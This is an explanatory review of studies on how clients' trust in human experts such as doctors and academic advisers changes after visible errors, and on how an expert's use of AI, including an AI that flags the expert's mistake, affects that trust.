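# Trust in human experts after advisory errors, with and without AI assistance

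## What trust in an expert is and how studies measure it

People take advice from doctors, lawyers and academic advisers mostly because they cannot work out the answer themselves. A client who sees an expert make a mistake may think the expert less competent, trust them less, and go to someone else next time. AI systems now check some of this work, sometimes where the client can see. A visible correction could either protect the expert's standing or damage it further.

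In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had people play Alex, a student planning next year's courses in an online chat with an adviser, Sophia. In one version, Alex picks some electives from a list, and Sophia doesn't notice that one is invalid. An AI system monitoring the session flags the course, Alex and Sophia correct it, and the final schedule meets every requirement. Other versions varied whether there was a mistake and whether the AI was present. The scene raises the question of whom Alex trusts less, and whom more, after the AI catches something that an adviser ought to know.

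### Relying on advice one cannot check

Alex is epistemically dependent on an expert, and the standard account of this dependence is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A layperson has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson has not done the inquiry, often could not, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and may not understand it. Hardwig thinks deferring is still rational, because people who insisted on checking everything themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

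The ignorance that makes people need an expert also makes it hard for them to tell a good one from a bad one. A patient may suspect that a doctor is incompetent, but would generally have to know what doctors know to be sure. Asking other doctors helps somewhat, but the patient is then relying on them instead.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that laypeople have more to go on than this suggests. They can watch how experts answer each other's arguments, see whether other experts agree, and check credentials, track records and who is paying. A quick and smooth manner is a poor guide, because people can learn it without learning the subject. Goldman suspects that track records are the best guide. He argues that laypeople can score some of an expert's past answers, because some questions that only experts can answer at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer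 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell.

A flagged mistake similarly gives Alex, who previously had no way to tell whether Sophia knew the rules, one piece of evidence that she missed a rule. The evidence is indirect, because Alex is relying on the software to be right, and a single mistake is a very short track record. But it may be all the performance data a client ever gets. A colleague who had seen Sophia's last two hundred schedules would probably give the mistake little weight.

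Alex also depends less on the expert than a patient would. A determined student could read the degree rules. The only reason participants couldn't is that Kim and colleagues gave them no way to check. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) later used the design with an ultrasound scan of the leg, where most patients would be unable to judge the quality of the image.

### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

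Clients judge an expert's honesty as well as competence, because an expert can know the right answer and still give a slanted one. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The researchers with company sponsors were presumably no less skilled.

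The questionnaire that both 2026 experiments use, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory or METI, therefore yields three separate scores. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, define them roughly as follows:

- **Perceived expertise** is how knowledgeable and well trained the expert seems. Sample items are competent–incompetent and qualified–unqualified.
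- **Perceived integrity** is how far the expert seems honest, fair and faithful to the standards of the profession. Sample items are honest–dishonest and fair–unfair.
- **Perceived benevolence** is how far the expert seems to have other people's interests at heart. Sample items are considerate–inconsiderate and responsible–irresponsible.

Respondents rate the expert on a seven-point scale between the two adjectives in each pair. Hendriks and colleagues started with 18 pairs and gave them to 237 people who had just read an invented blog post by a scientist about a drug that was supposed to sharpen thinking. A factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, produced three groups. The researchers dropped two pairs that did not fit cleanly into any group, one of which was reliable–unreliable. A second sample of 345 students confirmed the three groups, and the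 researchers dropped two more pairs, helpful–hindering and unselfish–selfish. That left 14 pairs, with six for expertise and four each for integrity and benevolence. The same structure fitted again, with good reliability, in *Pre-service teachers’ perceived value of general pedagogical knowledge for practice*, a later study in which trainee teachers rated the writers of texts.

The last test is the most useful for interpreting studies of expert error. Hendriks and colleagues showed 137 people short descriptions of six people who might have written a neurology post, each strong or weak on a single quality. Ratings differed most on the quality described, but they also differed on the others. A neurologist who had withheld inconvenient findings scored 2.40 on integrity, against 5.93 for one who published all his data. He also scored lower on expertise (4.75 against 5.90), though nothing in the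 description questioned his knowledge. Differences in expertise had a smaller effect on integrity ratings. A medical student in his third semester scored far below an eminent professor on expertise (3.80 against 6.37) but only about a third of a point lower on integrity.

So if all three of Sophia's scores drop after her mistake, part of the drop may reflect Alex's general bad impression of her rather than separate conclusions that she is ignorant, dishonest and uncaring.

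For the advising study, Kim and colleagues turned the METI's adjective pairs into questions about the session, such as how competent the adviser seemed in putting together the schedule. They also kept 16 items, including the two pairs that Hendriks and colleagues had dropped at the second stage. One of those two pairs now asks whether the adviser helped or hindered the scheduling. An adviser who lets an invalid course through has hindered it a little, so this item may increase the expertise penalty, though probably only slightly because it is one item in seven.

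### Ratings of the adviser, the AI and the pair

The METI covers only the human adviser, so Kim and colleagues used three short statements to measure trust in the adviser, the AI assistant, and the two as a team. Participants rated how far they agreed that the adviser is trustworthy, that they can trust the information the adviser presents, and that they have "a good feeling when relying on the advisor". They then did the same for the AI and for the team. People who saw no AI rated only the adviser.

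The statements come from Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, which used them to compare three kinds of medical visit. Riedl and colleagues gave 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland twelve short stories in which a patient saw a doctor, a doctor with an AI system, or a chatbot alone. A typical item concerned the diagnosis decision. Participants in the advising study have a harder task, because each rates three parties to the same event minutes after watching one of them make a mistake. For instance, it is not clear whether someone who rates "the team" is judging the finished schedule, averaging the two members, or mostly thinking about Sophia.

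The last two measures are single questions. For general trust, participants rate the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. For reuse intention, they rate how likely they would be to use the same adviser again, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

### Trust, reliance, blame and liability

All of these ratings record attitudes or intentions, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice or coming back. The two often go together, but Alex may have lost all faith in Sophia and still return next term because the department has only one adviser. Hendriks and colleagues say that the METI measures how trustworthy an expert seems, and they leave open how well its scores predict whether people will follow the advice. Reuse intention falls between attitude and behaviour. It concerns an action, but participants only have to answer a question, while real clients who switch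 experts face waiting lists, fees and the bother of starting again with a stranger.

Blame is a judgement that someone was at fault for a particular event, whereas trust is mostly an expectation about how that person will do next time. Alex might blame Sophia for carelessness and still expect her to be fine in future. Alex might also not blame a trainee in her first week for a mistake, but still ask for someone else. Kim and colleagues write that responsibility stayed with the human adviser, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from the trust ratings and never asked about responsibility directly.

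Legal liability is different again, because a court decides who must compensate whom, and a negligence claim normally requires a loss. Alex may be annoyed but has a valid schedule, and so has no loss to sue over.

Trust and blame do influence each other. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one participant trusted health information from human professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform people. For that person, having someone who would answer for a mistake was a reason for trust. AI involvement could still change blame without changing trust, or the reverse.

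The final outcome matters just as much. Sophia's error was corrected, and every participant in both 2026 experiments saw a successful final result. When a doctor in a story misses a tumour and the patient dies, people react to both the error and the death, and their reactions are hard to separate. If one study finds that AI support makes people judge an expert more leniently and another finds no difference, the two may not disagree, because one may have asked jurors about fault after an injury and the other may have asked clients about trust after a near miss.

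### Where the loss could land

There are four main possibilities after Sophia's mistake, based on a list in the introduction to Kim and colleagues' ultrasound study. The table shows the pattern of ratings that would point to each. "Falls" and "rises" mean lower or higher ratings among people who saw the error than among people who saw the same set-up without it.

| Where trust lands | Trust in the adviser | Trust in the AI | Trust in the team |
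|---|---|---|---|
| The loss stays with the expert | Falls | No change | No change |
| The AI gains | Falls | Rises | Could go either way |
| The team loses too | Falls | No change | Falls |
| The loss is shared | Falls, but less than it would without AI | Falls | Falls |

Real data may not fit a single row. Trust in the AI could rise while trust in the team falls, if people like the software but want a better adviser using it. Or the adviser's rating could fall less with AI than without it while the ratings of the AI and the team stay the same. That would mean using AI reduced the loss of trust in the adviser without shifting any of it to the AI or the team.

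A gain in the AI's rating is harder to detect than the table suggests, because the comparison group also saw an AI that worked properly but had no errors to catch. If that group already rates the AI near the top of the scale, catching an error can't raise the rating much.

Concluding from a row that the adviser lost more trust than the AI requires a direct test of the difference between the two changes, even if trust in the adviser clearly falls and trust in the AI shows no clear change. Kim and colleagues point out that they did not run this test on the ultrasound data.

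### Main effects, interactions and effect sizes

In an invented example, students rate their general trust in Sophia out of 100. Without AI, those who see no mistake give her 90, and those who see one give her 70. With AI, the ratings are 86 and 78.

A **main effect** is the difference that one factor makes on average, across all versions of the other. The error penalty is 20 points without AI and 8 with it, so the main effect of the error is their average, 14 points. The main effect of AI is only 2 points, since Sophia averages 80 without it and 82 with it.

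An **interaction effect** is a difference between differences. Here, AI shrinks the penalty from 20 points to 8, so the interaction is 12 points. AI can have almost no main effect on trust in Sophia and still remove more than half of the penalty for her mistake, which is why a study of whether AI reduces the penalty has to test the interaction. Researchers call a main effect or an interaction statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than some set share of the time, usually 5%.

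An **effect size** measures how big a difference is, which a significance test does not. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings. A 14-point penalty with a standard deviation of 20 points therefore gives a *d* of 0.7. Eta squared is the share of the total variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. A common variant, partial eta squared, excludes the variation that other factors explain.

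In the study by Riedl and colleagues, for example, the choice of doctor, doctor with AI, or chatbot accounted for 44% of the variation in trust on the partial measure, and the branch of medicine for about 5%. The interaction between the two accounted for under 1%. People trusted every option less in psychiatry, and the drop was largest for the doctor with AI. The 44% is not comparable with a figure from Kim and colleagues' experiments, because Riedl and colleagues had each person rate all twelve stories, while each participant in those experiments saw only one version. Having each person rate every story lets the analysis remove differences in how trusting people are in general.

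## Experiments on human advisers who make mistakes without AI

To tell whether AI changes how much trust Sophia loses after a mistake, we need to know how much she would lose without it. Psychologists have mostly studied this with guessing tasks, which have a right answer and let the researcher control how wrong the adviser is.

### How a judge-adviser experiment works

In a judge-adviser experiment, the "judge" receives the advice and makes the final decision. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports a typical one with 184 people, nearly all students. Each participant saw a photograph of a stranger's head and shoulders and estimated the person's weight. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then gave a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. The participant could revise the estimate before learning the true weight.

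The amount of revision gives a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from the adviser and settles on 160, they have moved halfway toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

The advisers were fictional. Some were right about all five of the first photographs, and the others were wrong about all five, by two to four ten-pound ranges. Participants then rated their adviser on six statements, such as "My advisor was competent" and "I trusted my advisor". Accurate advisers averaged 3.84 on a five-point scale, and inaccurate ones averaged 2.53. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

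The gap in the weight given to advice was similar for the last five photographs, when every adviser was right but participants no longer learned the true weights. So participants continued to discount the inaccurate advisers after their advice improved. They still moved their estimates more than halfway towards those of an adviser who had been wrong every time, possibly because they believed the adviser had a better picture.

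The weight of advice, which measures reliance, correlated only loosely with people's ratings of the adviser's credibility (0.44 in this experiment and 0.20 in a second one). A client's low rating of an expert is therefore weak evidence that the client will ignore the expert's next piece of advice.

### How much one mistake should matter

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight of advice in three studies and people's willingness to pay for advice in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. People also formed a view of an adviser quickly and then revised it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. The second finding matters more for Alex than the first, because Alex has no opinion about the degree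 rules to defend.

A rational client would often trust an adviser less after seeing a mistake. Suppose a client believes that 90% of advisers are careful and make a mistake in 5% of sessions, while the other 10% are careless and make one in 30% of sessions. In 1,000 first sessions, the 900 with careful advisers produce 45 mistakes and the 100 with careless advisers produce 30. If the client sees a new adviser make a mistake, the chance that this adviser is careful falls from 90% to 60% (45 out of 75).

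One mistake lowers the client's trust in the adviser by 30 points, from 90% to 60%. A session without a mistake would have raised it by only about 2 points, because the client expected nearly every adviser to succeed. After the mistake, the adviser needs six good sessions in a row to bring trust back to 90%.

The chance that the next session goes well falls only from 92.5% to 85%, because even careless advisers usually get things right. A client can therefore reasonably become much less confident that an adviser is careful and still follow most of the advice.

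A mistake should lower belief that an adviser is careful by an amount that depends on how much more often careless advisers make that mistake than careful ones do. In the table, the starting belief is always 90% and only the mistake varies.

| Mistake | Careful advisers make it | Careless advisers make it | Chance the adviser is careful, after one mistake | Chance of avoiding the mistake next time |
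|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slip | 5% | 30% | 60% | Falls from 92.5% to 85% |
| Elementary blunder | 1% | 20% | 31% | Falls from 97% to 86% |
| Error in a hard case | 20% | 25% | 88% | Stays at about 79% |

A sharp fall in trust is reasonable after a blunder but excessive after an error in a hard case. It is also excessive when the adviser has a long record. After ten mistakes in two hundred sessions, Sophia is almost certainly the kind of adviser who errs 5% of the time, so an eleventh mistake should barely change a client's trust. After an ordinary slip, no client should expect an adviser to succeed less than 70% of the time, because even a careless one succeeds that often.

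In practice, clients don't know these percentages. Failing to notice that an elective is invalid looks like a basic mistake for someone whose job is to know the rules, but Alex can't tell whether the rule was obvious or obscure.

Leaving an adviser can be rational even when trust has fallen only a little. In the example, a new adviser picked at random has a 92.5% chance of getting the next session right, compared with 85% for the one who made a mistake. If switching had no downside, the client should switch after a single mistake. So a large drop in people's intention to use an adviser again isn't by itself a sign of overreaction, especially in an experiment where they lose nothing by switching.

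Experts may respond by becoming more cautious. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an expert who advises a series of people and cares about reputation. In the model, if failures are at least as informative as successes, an expert with a better reputation needs as much evidence or more before giving advice, presumably because they have more to lose.

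### Confidence makes an error more costly

An error damages an adviser's credibility more if the adviser sounded sure. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found this in two experiments on testimony, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people in one experiment compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it apparently changed how people interpreted the confident witness's manner.

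In two later experiments, people chose between opposing witnesses. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. People preferred well-calibrated witnesses, who were sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. On this account, people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge only until they get evidence about whether a witness's confidence matches their accuracy.

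In the weight-guessing experiment, half of the advisers claimed about 95% confidence on average and the other half about 30%. Among confident advisers, credibility was 4.00 for those who were right and 2.23 for those who were wrong, a difference of 1.77 points. Among cautious advisers, the ratings were 3.67 and 2.84, a difference of 0.83 points. The interaction between confidence and accuracy was statistically significant for credibility but not for weight of advice, so there was no clear evidence that misplaced confidence also made participants rely less on the advice.

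People may judge a confident speaker's mistake less harshly if the confidence was justified at the time. In other experiments, people regained trust in the speaker after learning that strong evidence had supported the mistaken claim.

These effects depend on the client finding out about the error. Sah and colleagues ran a second experiment with 377 people in which some learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could pay to learn. With free feedback, accurate advisers scored 4.34 on credibility and inaccurate ones 2.69. Without feedback, the scores were 3.34 and 3.40, so advisers who were wrong every time lost no credibility. Confident advisers now had more influence than cautious ones, with a weight of advice of 0.93 compared with 0.60.

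Some participants could check their adviser by giving up one ticket in a lottery for a $100 prize in exchange for feedback. Only 44% ever did so. The share was 53% among those with a cautious adviser and 35% among those with a confident one.

Most clients of real experts are probably closer to the group without feedback. Alex would have been too if the software had not flagged the course, or had alerted only Sophia. Because it alerted both of them, Alex got feedback without having to seek it, which made both an error penalty and a fix to the schedule possible.

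### Bad outcomes and good decisions

People also think less of advisers who made a sensible decision and were unlucky. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

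Students rated a physician's decisions in seven pairs of cases, each with a good-outcome version and a bad-outcome version. On average, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, although outcomes had affected the ratings of all seven.

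A later experiment in the same paper more closely resembles a client choosing an expert. Twenty-nine students predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a physician. The physician never carried out the procedure, so a death could not be due to the physician's poor surgery. Averaged over the six pairs of stories, a bad outcome lowered predicted competence by only about 3 points. More than half of that drop came from one pair, about a heart operation for which two studies gave conflicting estimates of the risk.

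The students' idea of a good decision mattered far more. In one story, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer to about 17%, still below the threshold, so the X-ray can't usefully change the treatment and the physician should skip it. Students rated the competence of physicians who skipped it at about 47, and of those who ordered it at about 76.

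The penalty for giving correct advice was almost 30 points. A client who can't check the advice may also be unable to recognise a mistake, and may punish an expert who didn't make one. The expert's standing then depends on whoever tells the client what counts as an error, such as a colleague, a website or an AI system.

Outcome bias probably helps Sophia, because her error does no damage in the end. She would presumably have lost more trust if Alex had discovered the invalid course a week before graduation.

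### Human errors compared with machine errors

The common belief that clients forgive a human more readily than a machine comes largely from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people. Participants forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus, participants saw the results of the human forecasts, the model's forecasts, both or neither, except in one study where everyone saw both.

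People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

In four of the five studies, however, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may well judge themselves more leniently than they judge an adviser. Only the last study, with 354 people, used another person's forecasts. Average confidence in that person, on a five-point scale, was about 3.06 among participants who had not seen the person's results and 2.88 among those who had. The corresponding averages for the model were 3.29 and 2.87. The difference was larger for the model (about 0.55 standard deviations, against 0.24 for the human), but confidence in the model also started higher, and the two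 ended up almost equal.

Even after losing some confidence in both the human and the model, participants still overestimated their accuracy. Participants who had seen no results guessed that the other person would come within five percentiles of the truth 45% of the time, and that the model would do so 53% of the time. After seeing one or the other perform, they lowered these guesses to 37% for the human and 38% for the model. The real figures were about 14% and 18%. Their mistake was to prefer the human, who was less accurate than the model.

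One possible reason is that participants expected the human to improve. They rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. It is reasonable to expect this of Sophia, who will presumably look out for this rule next term, but it made little sense in the last study because the other person had already made all the forecasts.

Later research limits the claim. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Across six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that laypeople follow advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm. Algorithm appreciation is compatible with algorithm aversion, since people can favour an algorithm at first and drop it after seeing it fail. In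 the 2015 studies too, participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human.

Whether people trust a human or an AI more also depends on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) ran a judge-adviser experiment in which more than 1,100 people received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People changed their answers more often for the AI when dating a painting, recognising a city or guessing someone's income, and more often for humans when spotting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about who was better at each task. When people did change their answers, the label made little difference to the size of the change. Participants never learned whether the advice was right, so the experiment, like the algorithm appreciation results, concerns trust before an error.

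The best evidence that people aren't especially tolerant of human error comes from three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 people in the final samples. Participants decided on loans, judged simulated X-rays or checked chemical containers, with recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision program or an experienced colleague. For half of them, the seventh of ten recommendations was plainly wrong. In the loan task, for example, the wrong recommendation was to give a full loan to someone with no job and a lot of debt.

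In the loan task, average trust in the colleague was 81.5 out of 100 without the error and 77.7 with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other two tasks, the error clearly reduced trust. People trusted the colleague more than the machines whether or not there was an error. In the X-ray task, for instance, the averages were 82.6 for the colleague and 65.7 for the AI. But people did not forgive the colleague more readily than the machines.

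These experiments resemble expert advice more than the 2015 studies do, because the human adviser had relevant experience and made one mistake among nine good recommendations. The loss of about 4 points for one visible error also seems small compared with the example of the rational client. But the researchers excluded the 77 people who followed the bad recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether those people were inattentive or too trusting. The results therefore describe people who, unlike Alex, could see for themselves that the advice was wrong.

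A client may not be more lenient with a human expert than with an AI that makes the same mistake. Participants lost more trust in the machine than in the human when the human was themselves or another participant, but not when the human was an experienced colleague. Sophia's case differs from both because the human is wrong and the AI is right.

### From guessing tasks to professional advice

The size of the penalty in these experiments doesn't carry over directly to a doctor or an academic adviser. The advisers in the weight-guessing task had no qualifications or duties and had known the participant for only a few minutes. A professional starts with more trust and so can lose more of it. A record built over years with a client should reduce that loss, but a one-session experiment can't show which effect is larger.

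The error rate is also unrealistic. Being wrong five times out of five gives people far more reason to distrust an adviser than a single mistake does, so the 1.31-point loss of credibility is probably a poor estimate of the loss after one mistake.

The ratings also don't show which part of trustworthiness suffered. In the weight-guessing task, the six statements covered competence, trust, liking and reliability, and people answered them so similarly that Sah and colleagues averaged them into one score. A client who thinks a kind and honest adviser has become careless could therefore give the same score as one who has stopped liking the adviser.

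Trust between an adviser and a client can also depend on things other than accuracy. *Trust is a two way street* reports research on whether people rely more on advisers who show trust in them, even though such trust is typically a poor guide to the quality of the advice. A stranger who supplies a number on a screen has hardly any chance to show such trust. The stranger also cannot explain what went wrong, apologise or correct the mistake before it does harm, whereas Sophia can do all three while Alex is still in the chat.

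## Vignette experiments on professionals who use AI when nothing goes wrong

Clients may think differently of an expert who uses AI even if the expert does nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, students who saw no mistake rated Sophia 90 without AI and 86 with it, and those who saw a mistake with AI rated her 78. Anyone who compared 78 with 90 would wrongly attribute the whole 12-point difference to the mistake, when 4 points came from the use of AI.

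Most of the evidence on AI use without errors is about doctors. It comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read versions of a short story that differ in one detail and then rate the characters.

### Telling people that a doctor uses AI

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group saw no mention of AI, while the others read that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor on five-point scales.

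| Advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating by a small but statistically significant amount. On a 1-to-5 scale, competence fell by 0.14 to 0.27 points and trustworthiness by 0.22 to 0.27. Willingness to make an appointment fell the most, by 0.29 to 0.46 points (Cohen's *d* of 0.28 to 0.41), which may be because a patient loses almost nothing by turning down an unfamiliar doctor.

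The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly. This is odd if people were worried about medical mistakes, since software that handles appointments or billing has little to do with diagnosis. Some participants may have disliked the advertising more than the AI, because a doctor who puts AI on a billboard could seem to be selling something.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a much larger effect. In June 2024, they told 1,762 Americans about Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise in treating their illness. One group read nothing about AI, and another read that Doctor M didn't use it. The other two groups read that Doctor M used AI "such as ChatGPT" either moderately or extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments.

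On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to seek help from Doctor M was 0.50 with no mention of AI and 0.63 when the doctor avoided it. It was 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. Compared with no mention, AI use lowered the average by 16% to 20% of the scale. The equivalent drop for the doctors in the advertisements was 7% to 12%.

Chen and Cui's main analysis combines the two groups without AI and the two groups with it, giving averages of about 0.57 without AI and 0.32 with it. Roughly a quarter of that gap comes from people's extra enthusiasm for a doctor who explicitly avoids AI. For Sophia, the comparison with the group that saw no mention of AI is more relevant, because an adviser who works alone doesn't normally announce that she has no AI.

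Naming ChatGPT probably made the effect larger. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose tool that anyone can use. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Doctor M, so they had to judge the doctor mostly by the sentence about AI.

The aversion was similar across age, gender, education and political party. It was weaker among people who used AI often, but only 17% of the sample used it very or extremely frequently. If using AI makes people more comfortable with it, the penalty should shrink as more people use it. But it could also be that people who already trust AI choose to use it more.

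### What the AI does, and when the doctor sees it

Whether using AI lowers trust in a doctor seems to depend on how the doctor uses it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, including a glaucoma check-up and an emergency with a detached retina. The doctor always made the final decision.

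In the first experiment, with 489 people, the doctor worked alone, used AI that highlighted features in retinal images, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Average trust in the doctor's decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis significantly lowered trust compared with either alternative, while highlighting alone did not differ significantly from no AI.

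Several participants wrote that they would want the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment, with 570 people. In some versions, the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. In others, the doctor first looked at only the images and gave the patient an assessment, then checked the AI's output.

| AI support | Trust in the decisions | Doctor's trustworthiness | Sense that the doctor ignores the patient's circumstances | Willingness to follow the advice |
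|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlights features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlights features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggests a diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggests a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

When the doctor saw the case and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower with AI that suggested a diagnosis than with AI that only highlighted features. When the doctor judged the case alone first, the gap was 0.19 points and not significant. The interaction between the type of AI and its timing was significant. A doctor who judged the case before seeing the AI's diagnosis was trusted no less than a doctor without AI.

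Highlighting raised trust by about a third of a point compared with no AI. The first experiment found a gain of only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that highlighting helps. But neither experiment fits the idea that any mention of AI makes patients trust a doctor less.

AI use affected people's willingness to follow the advice less than it affected their trust. In the first experiment, average willingness was 5.55 without AI, 5.62 with highlighting and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis, and none of the differences was significant. In the second, willingness was lowest when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis along with the images. It was significantly lower than in both versions with highlighting, but not significantly lower than in the version without AI. The interaction with timing was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

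Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every story ended with a worrying result that required action. A patient who doubts how the doctor reached a diagnosis may still accept treatment to be safe, but might be less compliant if the doctor and the AI had found nothing wrong and sent them home. Most answers were also near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect.

Sophia's session resembles the version in which the doctor judges first, because she and Alex choose the courses and the AI then only flags problems. These results therefore suggest that a monitoring AI would reduce trust in her little or not at all if she made no mistake. The effect might depend on whether the expert requests the check or the AI flags a problem unprompted, which Kim and colleagues varied in their ultrasound study.

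### Computer aids, colleagues and asking for help

In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students imagined that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. They rated doctors who used a computer-based diagnostic aid as less capable than doctors who did not.

One possible reason is that needing any help makes a doctor look less able. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested this by comparing a computer aid with an expert colleague. People rated a doctor who made the diagnosis unaided significantly higher than one who used the computer, but not significantly higher than one who asked the colleague. They seem to have objected to the computer rather than to asking for help. In another of the experiments,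 people who felt more in control of their own health felt more negative about care that involved the aid.

*Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015) found that people saw those who asked for advice as more competent than those who didn't. In one of the experiments, which the researchers also describe in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, 170 students completed a brain teaser and then received a message from a partner who was about to do the same one. The partner, actually a computer program, either just wished them well or also asked for advice. Students who were asked for advice rated the partner as more competent than the other students did.

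This result doesn't easily apply to a client who watches an expert consult an AI system. The students were rating someone who had asked *them*, and the researchers attribute much of the effect to flattery. The benefit was greater when people asked the rater rather than someone else, when the task was difficult, and when they asked an expert. In a follow-up, an experimenter asked people about a subject they knew little about, and they thought less of the experimenter for asking. A client who watches Sophia consult software isn't flattered by it, and may think Sophia should be able to answer the question herself.

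This paper is also listed on Many Co-Authors, a website that Gino's co-authors set up to record where the data in her joint papers came from. The site covers all of those papers, so the listing doesn't imply that anything is wrong with this one.

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) found that a doctor's use of AI had little overall effect on trust in the doctor. In April 2019, the researchers surveyed 398 current and former patients of a Dutch university hospital. Some imagined being the parent of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended a treatment either alone or with support from an AI system.

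In the arthritis story, the median ratings for competence, integrity and benevolence were all 6.0 out of 7, with or without AI. In the sepsis story, AI lowered median competence from 5.8 to 5.6 and median integrity from 6.3 to 6.0, but neither drop was statistically significant. Benevolence stayed at 5.8.

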